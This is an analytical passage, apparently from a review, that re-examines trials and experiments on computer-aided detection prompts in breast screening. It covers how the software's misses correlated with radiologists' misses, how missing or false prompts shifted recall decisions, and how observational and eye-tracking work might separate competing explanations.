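(The paper's own table of counts appears to have the "with CAD" and "without CAD" labels the wrong way round for cancers. Its text and its table of error rates agree with the arrangement above.)

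Alberdi and colleagues estimate the most that CAD could have helped these readers by assuming, optimistically, that readers with CAD recall every cancer it correctly prompts and every cancer they would have recalled without it. This is the parallel detection model with no errors of judgement. Under these assumptions, the 314 misses on prompted cancers disappear and the other 427 remain, so the miss rate falls from 24.7% to 14.3%, a potential gain of 10.5 percentage points. Warren Burhenne's earlier estimate, made in a similar way, was about 16 points.

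The miss rate actually fell to 24.2%. Readers made 17 fewer misses, about 5% of the possible reduction of 314. Chance is very unlikely to have hidden a ten-point gain, because the trial's confidence intervals for sensitivity were only four points wide.

Both assumptions were wrong. Of the 724 misses with CAD, 279 were on cancers that CAD had prompted in the right place, so the image analysis was not at fault in 39% of them. This supports Taylor and colleagues' point that prompts do not help with judgement. With CAD, readers also failed to recall some cancers that they had recalled without it.

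### Reader and computer missed the same cancers

Even the potential gain was smaller than it might have been, because CAD tended to miss the cancers for which readers most needed help. The counts allow a direct calculation of the covariance from the theory of software diversity. Unaided readers missed 24.7% of cancers and CAD missed 25.0%. If these failures had been independent, both would have failed on

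0.247 × 0.250 = 0.062

of the decisions. The actual figure was 427 out of 2,994, or 0.143, which is 2.3 times as high. The covariance is the difference, about 0.081.

Under the two optimistic assumptions, readers using prompts would miss only the cancers that both they and CAD miss on their own, so the joint failure rate of 14.3% is the lowest miss rate that prompts could achieve. If readers and CAD had failed independently, that rate would have been 6.2%. Their tendency to fail on the same cancers therefore reduced the potential benefit of prompts by about 8 percentage points.

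The results for the two groups of cancers show the same tendency for the software to miss cancers that readers had missed in the clinic. CAD prompted 36 of the 40 cancers that routine screening had detected, which matches the 90% sensitivity reported for it elsewhere. But it prompted only 9 of the 20 interval cancers, according to *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013).

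Readers' misses were also concentrated on a few cancers. Without CAD, 18 of the 60 cancers were recalled by all 50 readers. At least half of the readers missed another 15, which accounted for 519 of the 741 misses (70%). These 15 overlap heavily with the 15 that CAD missed, but the two groups are not identical. Povyakalo and colleagues report that CAD correctly prompted 4 of the 15 difficult cancers and 37 of the other 45. That makes 41 in total, but the same paper elsewhere gives 45, so at least one of these figures must be slightly wrong. Even if the four missing cancers were all difficult ones, CAD would have prompted only 8 of those 15, still a much lower proportion than 37 of 45.

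The covariance of 0.081 is specific to this set of cases. The investigators combined ordinary screen-detected cancers with 20 that readers were known to have missed. This ensured that difficulty varied widely, which allows a larger covariance. A set with fewer interval cancers would probably give a lower figure.

CAD could have helped readers more without detecting more cancers. If its 15 misses had all been among the 18 cancers that every unaided reader recalled, its sensitivity would still have been 75%, but the lowest achievable miss rate would have been zero instead of 14.3%. Alberdi and colleagues therefore suggest tuning CAD to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, perhaps separately for each reader, though they acknowledge that the gain depends on how far the algorithms can be adjusted.

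### Correlation is not influence

When readers could see the prompts, they missed 59.4% of the cancers that CAD had missed and 12.4% of those it had prompted, a gap of 47 percentage points. Someone who saw only this half of the trial might conclude that readers were following the prompts when deciding what to recall.

The other half of the trial rules that out as the main explanation. Without prompts, the same readers missed 57.1% of the first group and 14.0% of the second, a gap of 43 points. Nearly all of the association existed without CAD's influence, because the cancers that CAD missed were harder to see.

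The gap of 0.47 is the coherence index, t(x), for all the trial's cancers treated as one class. An analyst who interpreted it as a measure of influence would greatly overestimate the benefit of better prompts.

That leaves the difference between the two gaps, about 4 points. With CAD, readers' miss rate was 1.6 points lower for cancers that CAD prompted and 2.3 points higher for those it did not. This pattern would be expected if prompts influence readers, but readers' inconsistency could also produce differences of this size.

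### Decisions that changed

For a more sensitive test, Alberdi and colleagues compared each reader's decisions on the same case with and without CAD. They counted only the pairs in which one decision was right and the other wrong. A change is "better" if the reader was wrong without CAD and right with it, and "worse" if the reverse happened. Because the reader and the films are the same in both conditions, the difficulty of a case cannot favour either one. A difficult cancer may produce more changes, but if prompts have no influence, changes in each direction should be about equally common.

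| CAD output | Worse with CAD | Better with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, missed by CAD | 89 | 73 |
| Cancer, correctly prompted | 113 | 147 |
| Normal case, at least one prompt | 495 | 443 |
| Normal case, no prompt | 42 | 103 |

For cancers, decisions changed in 422 of 2,988 complete pairs, or about one in seven. Many of these changes may have had nothing to do with CAD, because people who read the same films twice do not always reach the same decision. The 113 in the second row therefore cannot all be assumed to be cancers that readers missed because of a correct prompt. No reader examined a set twice without CAD, so the trial did not measure how often readers change their decisions anyway. The evidence for CAD's effect comes from comparing how many decisions changed for the better with how many changed for the worse.

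The odds that a change was for the worse were 89 to 73 (1.22) when CAD had missed the cancer and 113 to 147 (0.77) when CAD had prompted it correctly, an odds ratio of 1.58. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how probable counts this uneven would be if the correctness of the output made no difference, gives p = 0.027.

This supports the claim that wrong output led to worse decisions than correct output did, but it is weaker evidence that wrong output led to worse decisions than no output. If CAD had no effect on the cancers it missed, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 89 to 73 would occur about one time in four. For correctly prompted cancers, a split at least as uneven as 147 to 113 would occur by chance about one time in 25.

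These calculations also overstate the evidence by treating every change as independent. The 162 changes after wrong output came from only 15 cancers, and one unusual cancer could have contributed many of them. Alberdi and colleagues' second test partly deals with this by counting each cancer once. For every cancer, they took the share of readers who missed it without CAD, subtracted the share who missed it with CAD, and compared the results for correct and incorrect output. The difference was still significant, but barely (p = 0.045), and leaving out the cancers that all readers recalled in both conditions moved the p-value to 0.0498. In an exploratory study with several tests, results this close to the usual limit of 0.05 are only suggestive.

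A study by Taplin and co-workers, published in 2006, found a similar pattern with different readers and films. Alberdi and colleagues describe it in their handbook chapter. In the study, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. With CAD, they became more sensitive to visible cancers that it prompted and less sensitive to those that it did not. This result makes the harm in the British data more credible.

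### Healthy women without a prompt

The influence of CAD is much clearer in decisions about healthy women. CAD placed no prompt on 21 of the 120 normal cases. Readers recalled 15.5% of these women without CAD and 9.7% with it. Alberdi and colleagues compared four groups (cancers and normal cases, with correct and incorrect output) and found a significant difference in error rate between the two conditions only in this one. On the 99 normal cases with at least one false prompt, the recall rate rose from 18.9% without CAD to 20.0% with it.

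With CAD, readers made 61 fewer false recalls on the unprompted cases and 51 more on the prompted ones. The total fell only from 1,099 to 1,089, so specificity was almost the same with and without CAD.

In normal cases, the association between CAD's errors and readers' errors is due much more to CAD's influence on readers than it is in cancers. Without CAD, readers recalled the falsely prompted women only 3 percentage points more often than the others, so false prompts poorly predicted which normal cases readers would find suspicious. When readers could see the prompts, the difference grew to 10 points. Among the changed decisions, the odds ratio is 2.74 (p about one in ten million). The test that counts each case once gives p = 0.003.

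Readers recalled over a third fewer of these women when they had CAD. This is hard to reconcile with the intended procedure, in which prompts can add recalls but never remove them. Readers would produce this result if they took a blank printout as reassurance, or if they judged the films less strictly because they knew prompts would follow. Either habit spares healthy women unnecessary recalls but could delay diagnosis for a woman whose cancer CAD has missed.

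So the computer did influence readers. Alberdi and colleagues go further and argue that CAD had beneficial and detrimental effects that happened to cancel in the trial. The counts for normal cases support this. For cancers, both effects were small. There were 35 fewer misses on prompted cancers and 18 more on the others, whereas perfect use of the prompts would have prevented 314. Cancellation therefore explains only a little of the disappointing average, and readers' continued misses of correctly prompted cancers explain much more.

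### The crossover by difficulty

The other major finding of the reanalysis was that the effect of CAD changed with the difficulty of the cancer. Alberdi and colleagues write d for a cancer's difficulty without CAD, measured as the fraction of readers who missed it, and dp for its difficulty with CAD, so dp − d is negative if CAD helped and positive if it hurt. They used logistic regression, a standard method for modelling proportions, to fit a smooth curve of dp − d against d.

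The curve for all cancers crosses zero at a difficulty of about 0.6. With CAD, readers tended to miss fewer of the cancers below that difficulty and more of those above it, which over 60% of unaided readers had missed.

Part of the explanation is that CAD correctly prompted most of the easier cancers but put no prompt in the right place for most of the difficult ones. Correct prompts helped readers, but they did slightly worse with CAD when it missed the cancer. A single curve through all the cancers would therefore cross zero even if difficulty had no effect of its own. Alberdi and colleagues also fitted separate curves for cancers with correct and incorrect output, but the second group had only 15 cancers, too few to separate the effect of difficulty from that of CAD's errors very well. The readers' skill also matters, since only a reader who would have recalled a difficult cancer unaided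 can miss it because of CAD.

Regression to the mean can look like a real effect when researchers sort cases by a first measurement and then look for a change in a second. Suppose that readers have a 60% chance of missing each of ten cancers, with or without prompts. By chance, some of the cancers will have a miss rate of 70% in the first reading and others 50%, but the expected rate for all of them in the second reading is 60%. The apparently difficult cancers will seem to have become ten points easier, and the apparently easy ones ten points harder. The 18 cancers that every unaided reader recalled are an extreme example, since their miss rate could only stay at zero or rise. Four of them were missed at least once in the prompted condition.

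Regression to the mean would therefore make CAD seem to hurt readers on easy cancers and help them on difficult ones, which is the opposite of the observed crossover. It cannot have produced that crossover, and if anything the true effect is somewhat larger than the curve suggests. Alberdi and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2008 analysis by measuring difficulty over both conditions combined.

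The exact position of the crossover is less certain. Only 11 of the 60 cancers have a difficulty above 0.6 in the distribution that Povyakalo and colleagues published, so a few unusual cases could move the crossover or flatten the right-hand side of the curve. The 0.6 threshold is best treated as a rough description of this sample rather than a property of CAD.

### What another mix of cancers would do

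If the effect of CAD depends on the case, the trial's average depends on which cancers the investigators chose. The sequential model makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. Assume that the two movements in the trial would recur elsewhere: with CAD, readers miss 1.6 points fewer of the cancers that it prompts and 2.3 points more of those that it does not. If CAD misses a fraction m of all cancers, the change in readers' miss rate, in percentage points, is

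2.3 × m − 1.6 × (1 − m).

In the trial, CAD missed 25% of cancers (m = 0.25), which gives a fall of about 0.6 points, matching the readers' small average improvement. If CAD missed only 10%, as it did among cancers detected by routine screening, the fall would be about 1.2 points. There would be no benefit if CAD missed about 40% of cancers, and at higher miss rates, such as the 55% among the trial's interval cancers, readers would do worse with CAD than without it.

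The calculation treats all the cancers that CAD misses as one class, although some are much harder to detect than others, and it does not account for how rare cancer is in a clinic. The least certain figure is the loss of 2.3 points, which is based on 15 cancers. The true loss could easily be zero or several times as large.

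## An experiment with cancers the computer had missed

The trial included too few CAD misses to determine how much harm they do. CAD can miss a cancer by marking only the wrong places or by marking nothing. Each of the trial's three sets had only one or two cancers with no prompt, so the 50 readers' decisions about such cancers were based on just four or five women. Clinics could not easily supply more cases. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* explains that radiologists in a clinic do not know they have missed something unless a later scan or symptoms reveal it. Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of cases with many CAD failures for their 2004 paper.

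### Hiding a worse computer

R2 Technology supplied the cases from a collection it had used to train the software. The researchers made sure that the same version of the algorithms had processed both the old and the new cases. Half of the 60 women had cancer.

| CAD output | Cancers | Normal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the cancer | 10 | – |
| Prompts only in wrong places | 11 | 12 |
| No prompt | 9 | 18 |

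CAD missed two thirds of the cancers (20 of 30), compared with a quarter in the trial. These may not have been typical misses. Software usually does better on the cases its developers trained it on, so a cancer it missed among those cases could be unusually hard to see.

Twenty readers took part, all of whom had used CAD in the trial. If they noticed that it had become much less sensitive, they might change how they used it, so the researchers tried to make the session look like a continuation of the trial. They kept the set at 60 cases and gave the same instructions. The trial's sets had held 15 to 25 cancers, and the researchers hoped that nobody would notice five more. They also included 10 correctly prompted cancers, one fewer than the lowest number they listed for any trial set, so that readers would see about as many useful prompts as before and not notice the extra misses.

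The match was looser than the paper suggests. It lists at most 13 correctly prompted cancers in any trial set, but three sets of 13 cannot add up to the 45 that the group reported for the whole trial. CAD also left 27 of the 60 new cases without a prompt, against 7 to 13 in each trial set, and readers could see that. (The paper gives CAD's specificity on the new set as 27%, similar to the trial's, but 18 normal cases out of 30 is 60%.)

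The disguise evidently worked on some readers. Ten of the 20 completed a questionnaire afterwards. Eight of them thought the set had no more cancers than the earlier ones, and eight found the cases at least as easy. Four believed that CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the prompts more useful because fewer were distracting.

### A control group added afterwards

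In Study 1, the 20 readers examined every case once, always with CAD. For the sequential model, Alberdi and colleagues wanted to estimate P(Hf|Mf), the probability that the reader fails when the machine has failed. They did not plan to compare these readers with unaided ones.

The readers' average sensitivity was 52%, with individual readers ranging from 27% to 70%. In the trial, readers with CAD had averaged 76%. For seven of the nine cancers without a prompt, at least 18 of the 20 readers decided against recall, and for two of those seven, all 20 did.

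Either CAD's failures had misled the readers or the cancers were too hard to see. To find out, the researchers had 19 other readers examine the same films without CAD in Study 2. Their sensitivity averaged 68% (range 50% to 87%). This was below the usual level, so the cancers were hard to see, but it was 16 percentage points higher than in Study 1 (p < 0.001).

Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers from Study 2 re-examined the 30 cancers, knowing where each one was, and estimated how many readers would recall each woman. Their estimates agreed closely with the actual recall decisions in Study 2 (a correlation of 0.84). For seven cancers, at least three of the six expected almost nobody to recall the woman. For five of these, at least two of the six could not see the cancer even with a magnifying glass. Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the cancers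 were probably invisible on a mammogram, and repeated the analysis without them.

| Share of cases that readers recalled | With CAD (Study 1) | Without CAD (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |
| The 24 cancers that were probably visible | 61% | 73% |
| Of these: prompt on the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Of these: prompts only in wrong places (9) | 55% | 67% |
| Of these: no prompt (5) | 33% | 54% |
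| Normal cases with a false prompt (12) | 8% | 13% |
| Normal cases with no prompt (18) | 6% | 12% |

With the six doubtful cancers included, the figures are 53% against 66% for misplaced prompts and 21% against 46% for no prompt. The differences are statistically significant for both kinds of CAD miss but not for correctly prompted cancers.

Readers with CAD also made fewer false recalls. Their average specificity was 90%, compared with 86% in Study 2. (The breakdown in the table implies slightly higher figures, about 93% and 88%.) The overall difference is not statistically significant, but the difference for normal cases with no prompt is.

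A conference abstract, *Automation bias in medical decision making* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005), gives different numbers. It reports recall rates of 46% with CAD and 88% without it for cancers that had no prompt. This looks like a mistake, because in the full paper both numbers are for unaided readers. Their recall rate for those cancers was 46%, and 88% of their decisions on normal cases with no prompt were correct.

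Leaving out the six cancers shrank the gap in sensitivity between the groups from 16 points to 12, which is unexpected if no reader could see them. The sensitivities before and after imply that unaided readers recalled these six women nearly half the time, and readers with CAD less than a fifth of the time. A recall counts as correct whatever the reader's reason for it. The judges rated these breasts as dense and most of the films as technically poor, so readers may have recalled the women because of something other than the cancer. In that case, readers with CAD only made fewer lucky recalls. But if some of the cancers were visible, the analysis excludes cases on which CAD did much harm.

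### Whether CAD caused the difference

Alberdi and colleagues interpret the result as possible automation bias, meaning errors that people make with an automated aid but would not have made without it. Both groups read the same cases, which partly supports this interpretation. The hard cancers, poor films and high proportion of cancers therefore cannot explain on their own why one group did worse.

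The two studies used different readers, however, and the researchers did not assign them at random. They say they would have preferred random assignment, but they only thought of Study 2 after seeing the results of Study 1. They also avoided reusing the first group, partly because those readers might have remembered the cases. Their conference abstract calls the two groups the "experimental" and "control" conditions, which makes the comparison sound more planned than it was.

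Qualifications do not explain the gap. Twelve of the 20 readers in Study 1 were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 in Study 2, so any advantage from being a radiologist would have favoured Study 1, the group that did worse. Only 11 of the Study 2 readers had taken part in the trial, and the Study 2 group marked suspicious features on outline diagrams of the breasts instead of printed mammograms. Neither of these smaller differences seems likely to have added 12 points of sensitivity.

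The readers in Study 1 may also have been more reluctant to recall anyone, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. They recalled fewer cases in every row of the table, including healthy women and correctly prompted cancers. The odds of recall for cancers with no prompt were about 2.4 times as high in Study 2 as in Study 1, but they were also about 2.1 times as high for correctly prompted cancers and for normal cases with no prompt, and about 1.7 times as high for the other two categories.

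The gap is 21 percentage points for cancers without a prompt and 9 for correctly prompted cancers. In percentages, the harm therefore seems to be concentrated on cancers without a prompt, but a general reluctance to recall would produce much the same pattern, because it has more effect on a cancer that half of readers recall than on one that nine in ten recall.

CAD might have caused that reluctance, or Study 1 might have happened to include stricter readers. The 50-reader trial compared the same readers with and without CAD. With CAD, they recalled some kinds of case less often and others more often. CAD did not make those readers reluctant in general, so a difference between the groups in the later studies is a serious possibility.

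The 2004 paper also reports that, in the trial, readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman when reading without CAD tended to move towards "no recall" with it. They showed no similar shift for cancers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most decisions about healthy women are clear, so a reader who was unsure once would often be surer the next time anyway.

Comparing CAD's misses with its successes roughly allows for general reluctance. CAD missed 14 of the 24 visible cancers and correctly prompted the other ten. Readers with CAD failed to recall 53% of the cancers it missed, which is the estimate Study 1 was meant to provide, and 19% of those it prompted. With all 24 cancers treated as one class, the coherence index t(x) is the difference between these rates, 0.34. But unaided readers failed to recall 38% and 10% of the same two groups, a difference of 0.28. As in the trial,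 most of the association between readers' errors and CAD's errors therefore comes from the difficulty of the cancers.

That leaves 0.06, or 6 percentage points, that might depend on whether CAD was right. The same calculation for the trial gives 4 points. The two results are closer than the drop in sensitivity would suggest, although neither is precise.

Chance may also have affected the size of the 12-point gap. The significance test seems to have compared the readers' individual sensitivities. If so, the gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 20 points, which allows for variation among readers but not among cancers. Only five visible cancers with no prompt remained in the analysis, about as many as in the trial that the experiment was supposed to supplement.

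### Expecting a sensitive tool

Readers in Study 1 had learned in the trial that CAD finds most cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two thirds. Alberdi and colleagues concede that this may have influenced how readers approached the missed cancers and, more generally, that the behaviour they saw could be an artefact of the experiment. Their analyses and informal conversations with readers suggested that people adjust to how many cancers and CAD misses they expect.

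Readers who trusted a blank printout would certainly have missed cancers in this set, because a third of the cases without a prompt were cancers, compared with fewer than one in five in the trial. In ordinary screening in England the share would be below one in 100, because fewer than one woman in 100 has a cancer that screening finds, and CAD prompts most of those cancers.

For this reason, neither 52% nor 61% is a forecast of readers' sensitivity in a clinic. The objection matters less for the finding about individual cancers. The deception in Study 1 was realistic in that readers in a clinic also expect the tool to be sensitive and get no warning before it fails. The study differs from a clinic in how often readers meet a CAD miss. If CAD misses one cancer in ten, and readers' sensitivity to those cancers falls by 15 points (the gap between the two studies for the 14 that CAD missed),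 they miss 1.5 more cancers in every 100. Any extra cancers they find because of correct prompts would offset this.

The abundance of cancers could still have made CAD's influence larger or smaller than it would be in practice. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a later experiment in which students searched images where targets were either rare or common. Problems with CAD when targets were rare had prompted the experiment. The researchers showed 31 students the software's findings only after the students had selected a region themselves. This gave a small but significant benefit when targets were rare, and CAD's misses no longer affected the students' performance. The harm does not seem to depend on cancers being common, although students are not experienced readers.

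### Experiments with the same readers in every condition

Researchers can avoid the problem of unmatched groups by showing the same radiologists prompts of varying accuracy. Bin Zheng and his colleagues did this in experiments published in 2001 and 2004. For the 2001 paper, *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, seven radiologists read 120 cases on a screen. Of these, 85 contained masses or clusters of microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits that can indicate cancer).

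The seven radiologists worked in five display modes, one of which had no prompts. In the other four, the software prompted either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and added an average of either 0.5 or 2 false prompts per image. The radiologists performed significantly better with the most accurate prompts (90% and 0.5) than without prompts, but their performance fell as the prompts became less accurate. They also missed significantly more abnormalities in areas without a prompt. The trends were the same for all seven radiologists.

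False prompts had more effect on the detection of masses, while missing prompts had more effect on the detection of microcalcifications. A tool's overall sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to how much its errors will affect readers unless the mix of abnormalities is known.

The best prompts in this experiment were roughly as accurate as those reported for the ImageChecker, but that system prompted only 75% of the cancers in the British trial. Zheng's results suggest that such a drop in accuracy could reduce the benefit.

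In an experiment with the same design, one reader went further, ignoring the prompted areas and reporting only what was visible elsewhere. Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, found that this reader detected between 43% and 60% of the unprompted abnormalities, depending on the mode, compared with 76% when there were no prompts on the screen.

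These results come from only one reader, and the 76% covers all the abnormalities. If the software failed to prompt the harder ones, the comparison exaggerates the harm. The effect of false prompts is easier to interpret. When their number rose from 0.5 to 2 per image, the reader found fewer of the unprompted abnormalities. Prompts can therefore interfere with a search even when the reader does not use them to find anything.

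Taplin's 2006 study used the output of a real CAD program instead of setting the program's accuracy. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that his team started with more than 56,000 screening mammograms taken between 1996 and 1998 and selected 114 women who remained free of cancer for two years, 114 who developed it within a year, and 113 who developed it in the year after that. Nineteen radiologists read the set twice, six months apart, once with CAD and once without.

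For cancers that appeared within a year, the radiologists' sensitivity was as follows.

| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| Cancers that CAD marked | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Cancers that CAD did not mark | 37.4% | 30.1% |

The radiologists gained almost nothing when CAD marked the cancer and lost 7.3 points when it did not. This difference in CAD's effect was significant, and the later cancers showed a similar pattern. CAD slightly raised specificity, as in the British studies. Two thirds of the women developed cancer, so this set was even further from ordinary screening than the one in Study 1. But the experiment compared each radiologist's readings with and without CAD, so the result can't be due to one group having stricter readers.

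For cancers that CAD missed, the estimated loss of sensitivity is 2.3 percentage points in the British trial, 7.3 in Taplin's study, and 15 between Studies 1 and 2. The two smaller figures are better estimates of the effect because they come from comparing the same readers with and without CAD.

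## How readers used prompts and their absence

The experiments described so far were scored by which patients readers recalled. A recall does not show what the reader saw, and recalling a patient with cancer counts as correct even if the reader was reacting to a harmless shadow and never noticed the cancer. In the British trial, readers had also marked suspicious areas on paper and graded each one from 1 to 5. Alberdi and colleagues published an analysis of those marks in 2008.

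### Recalls for the wrong area

An expert radiologist located each cancer using the biopsy reports. A researcher then traced the cancer and CAD's prompts onto a transparent sheet, laid it over each reader's form, and recorded which marks coincided.

The 2008 paper gives 2,889 reading reports on 59 cancers (the documents for the sixtieth were no longer available), while the handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues gives 5,839. The smaller figure probably counts pairs of reports, each pair being one reader's two readings of the same cancer. Fifty readers who each read 59 cancers twice should have produced 5,900 reports, or 2,950 pairs. If 61 reports were missing, each from a different pair, 5,839 reports and 2,889 complete pairs would remain.

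The first analysis left out 14 obvious cancers, which all the readers had recalled both times. When a reader recalled one of the other 45, Alberdi and colleagues checked whether the reader had graded any cancerous area as suspicious, or at least as the most suspicious area on the mammogram. If not, they called the recall a "false-target recall".

| Decisions on 45 cancers | Without CAD | With CAD |
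|---|---|---|
| Recall, cancer identified | 1,242 | 1,254 |
| Recall for another area only | 196 | 196 |
| No recall | 704 | 692 |

About 13.5% of these recalls were based on an area that was not the cancer. This figure applies only to the 45 less obvious cancers. If readers always identified the 14 obvious ones, the share for all cancers would be about 9%. The 13.5% figure also depends on one expert's view of where the cancers were and on one of several possible definitions of a correct identification.

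Readers made 196 false-target recalls in each condition, but only 78 pairs of decisions were false-target recalls in both. When readers recalled a woman for the wrong area in one condition, they identified her cancer in the other condition about a quarter of the time and did not recall her at all about a third of the time.

Without CAD, readers failed to identify the cancer 900 times but still recalled the woman in 196 (22%) of those cases. They recalled 18% of the healthy women in the trial, so a reader who overlooks a cancer seems to treat the patient much like a healthy woman, and sometimes recalls her because of a false alarm. Such false alarms could partly explain why unaided readers in the follow-up experiment recalled women with probably invisible cancers nearly half the time, but that rate is well above both 22% and 18%.

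Sensitivity looks too high in studies that count recalled cases, because readers can recall a woman without identifying her cancer. Unaided readers recalled 67% of these 45 cancers but identified only 58%. Further tests might still have found the cancer in some of the other recalled women. The tests might also have concentrated on the wrong area or even the wrong breast, missing the cancer and damaging healthy tissue. The trial ended at the recall decision, so it could not show how often either would happen.

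Lucky recalls have less effect on the comparison between reading with and without CAD. With CAD, readers made 12 more recalls in total and 12 more for the right reason, so removing the lucky recalls does not change the trial's result. In another trial, a tool that placed enough false prompts could raise measured sensitivity by causing more lucky recalls, and its designers would conclude that it was helping readers find cancers.

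### What readers marked

The 45 mammograms contained 82 cancerous areas. CAD prompted 48 correctly, left 33 unprompted, and marked one as the wrong kind of abnormality. Alberdi and colleagues grouped that one with the unprompted areas. They compared how often readers marked each area at all and how often readers graded it 3 or higher, which they counted as "suspicious". The table gives the change with CAD, in percentage points.

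| | Marked at all | Graded suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Cancerous area, correctly prompted | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Cancerous area, not correctly prompted | −4.7 | −3.7 |
| All cancerous areas | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Harmless area with a false prompt | +12.3 | +4.9 |

(A separate analysis in the same paper puts both gains for correctly prompted areas at 2.8 points. The paper does not explain the difference.)

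The changes for all cancerous areas together are not statistically significant, but the other changes are, by a one-sided test. The evidence that correct prompts made readers more suspicious is weak, since the lower confidence bound for the 2.0-point increase is only 0.01. The evidence of harm is stronger, since the corresponding bound for the 3.7-point loss is a loss of 1.2 points.

The average change in suspicion across all cancerous areas depends on how many of them CAD prompted, which was 59%. With the same gains and losses, the average would have been zero if CAD had prompted about 65% of them, and positive if it had prompted more.

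These figures refute the simplest explanation of the trial's result, that readers ignored the prompts. The same readers saw the same films with and without CAD, and with CAD they became more suspicious of prompted areas and less suspicious of unprompted ones. If they had ignored the prompts, their judgements would not have depended on where CAD placed them. A general change in behaviour with CAD, such as greater caution, would have moved their judgements of all areas in the same direction.

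Readers marked falsely prompted areas 12.3 points more often, the largest number in the table, but graded them suspicious only 4.9 points more often. Many of the extra marks therefore had a low grade, perhaps because some readers were only recording that they had considered the prompt. The extra marks show that readers saw the prompts, which also changed their judgement, as the increase in suspicious grades shows.

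False-target recalls did not become more common, which may seem odd because all these harmless areas belonged to women with cancer. One possible explanation is that readers became more suspicious of prompted harmless areas and less suspicious of unprompted ones, much as recalls shifted among the trial's healthy women.

Readers' marks cannot show whether they missed an unprompted cancer because they did not look at it or because they looked and thought it harmless, since they would have left it unmarked in both cases.

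### Watching readers at work

The Edinburgh researchers had studied this question before the British trial, using PROMAM, a prompting tool they were helping to develop for British screening. *Computer-Aided Mammography* (Hartswood and Procter, 1999) describes readers who explained their reasoning aloud as they looked at films and printed prompts. One said that a prompt would probably lead him to recall a woman when he might otherwise not have, and compared the prompt to seeing that a first reader had been worried. Another described a "comfort factor" in the absence of a prompt, because she took this to mean that the tool had examined the area and dismissed it.

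*Prompting in practice* (Hartswood, Procter and Williams, 1998) reports a later, larger evaluation in which five radiologists read 2,002 old cases, including 102 cancers. For each case, one radiologist read the films with prompts and another read them without. The radiologists were told to look at the films first, use prompts only as cues to look again, and judge what they found from the films alone. Yet after 11 of 16 sessions with prompts, they said that prompts had affected at least one recall decision. Some found a missing prompt reassuring, and one added that it might sometimes be "falsely reassuring". Prompts seemed to matter most when the films were ambiguous.

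People do not always know what influenced them, so Hartswood and colleagues also examined the recalls that only one of the two radiologists had made. When that radiologist had prompts, 35 of 69 recalls (51%) were for a correctly prompted feature, compared with 31 of 96 (32%) when the radiologist had none. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). However, radiologists with prompts judged for themselves whether a prompt was correct, while a member of the PROMAM team and another radiologist judged the rest, which may have affected the difference. The difference could also have arisen because prompts helped radiologists notice more features, as the designers intended.

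*'Repairing' the Machine* (Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, 2003) reports similar research carried out during the trial of the ImageChecker. The observations took about a month in total and covered both the trial and everyday screening (Alberdi and colleagues, 2005). Here too, readers sometimes cited a missing prompt as a reason not to recall. One reader, looking at dense breasts, said she would probably recall a woman only because of a prompt.

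Readers also wanted to know why each prompt was there. They built up a set of beliefs about what the tool would and would not mark, which the researchers call its "biography". They often predicted a prompt before seeing it, and one PROMAM user thought she was right about half the time. Hartswood and colleagues encourage this habit because a reader who expects a prompt has already examined the feature. The researchers worry more about readers who learned to dismiss prompts from their shape or position on the printout, with barely a glance at the film. One radiologist said the tool was always "crying wolf" at the edge of the film and feared that a real cancer might appear there.

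These biographies could be wrong. PROMAM looked for calcifications and poorly defined masses, but readers came to think that it also looked for differences between the two breasts. Dense tissue tended to trigger false prompts, which fell on asymmetries only by chance. The reader who mentioned the comfort factor was reassured when PROMAM left asymmetries unmarked, even though it did not check for them.

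### Three explanations for the missed cancers

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes three main ways an aid could lead people to miss something they would have found without it.

Readers may search the films less thoroughly when they use computer prompts, either because they become less vigilant, trusting the computer to find anything important, or because checking false prompts uses up their time and attention. In 2005 the group reported no evidence of reduced attention in the trial or the follow-up experiment. But neither study recorded where readers looked, so this is only weak evidence against a less thorough search.

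Readers may instead see the cancer but be unsure about it, and take the missing prompt as reassurance. A reader who had meant to recall the woman but decides not to because there is no prompt is breaking the instructions, and could in principle notice this.

The third explanation is that readers raise their threshold for recall. A reader who knows that prompts will follow may provisionally choose "no recall" for a borderline case that she would have recalled if working alone, then keep that decision if no prompt appears. If the patient has cancer, CAD has caused the reader to miss it, even though she followed the procedure exactly. The higher threshold may be reasonable, because a clinic can handle only so many recalls, and if prompts add some, readers must make fewer elsewhere.

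All three explanations predict what happened in the trial, where readers using CAD recalled fewer of the women whose mammograms had no prompts, whether or not the women had cancer. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to know what readers did before their final decision.

| Explanation | Reader's gaze | Decision before prompts appear | Effect of a missing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less thorough search | Skips or barely touches the cancer | May already be a miss | May cut the search short |
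| Reassurance | Rests on the cancer | Same as without CAD | Turns a recall into "no recall" |
| Higher threshold | Rests on the cancer | "No recall" more often if the reader expects prompts | None |

Eye tracking can provide the evidence in the first column. Hartswood and Procter describe earlier work that classified missed abnormalities by whether the radiologist's gaze never came near them, passed over them briefly, or rested on them for some time. If CAD mainly increased the first two kinds of miss, that would suggest a less thorough search. Veeva's *AI timing in chest X-ray interpretation using eye tracking* describes a registered NHS study that will test whether clinicians examine an X-ray differently when they see AI output before their first look rather than after it.

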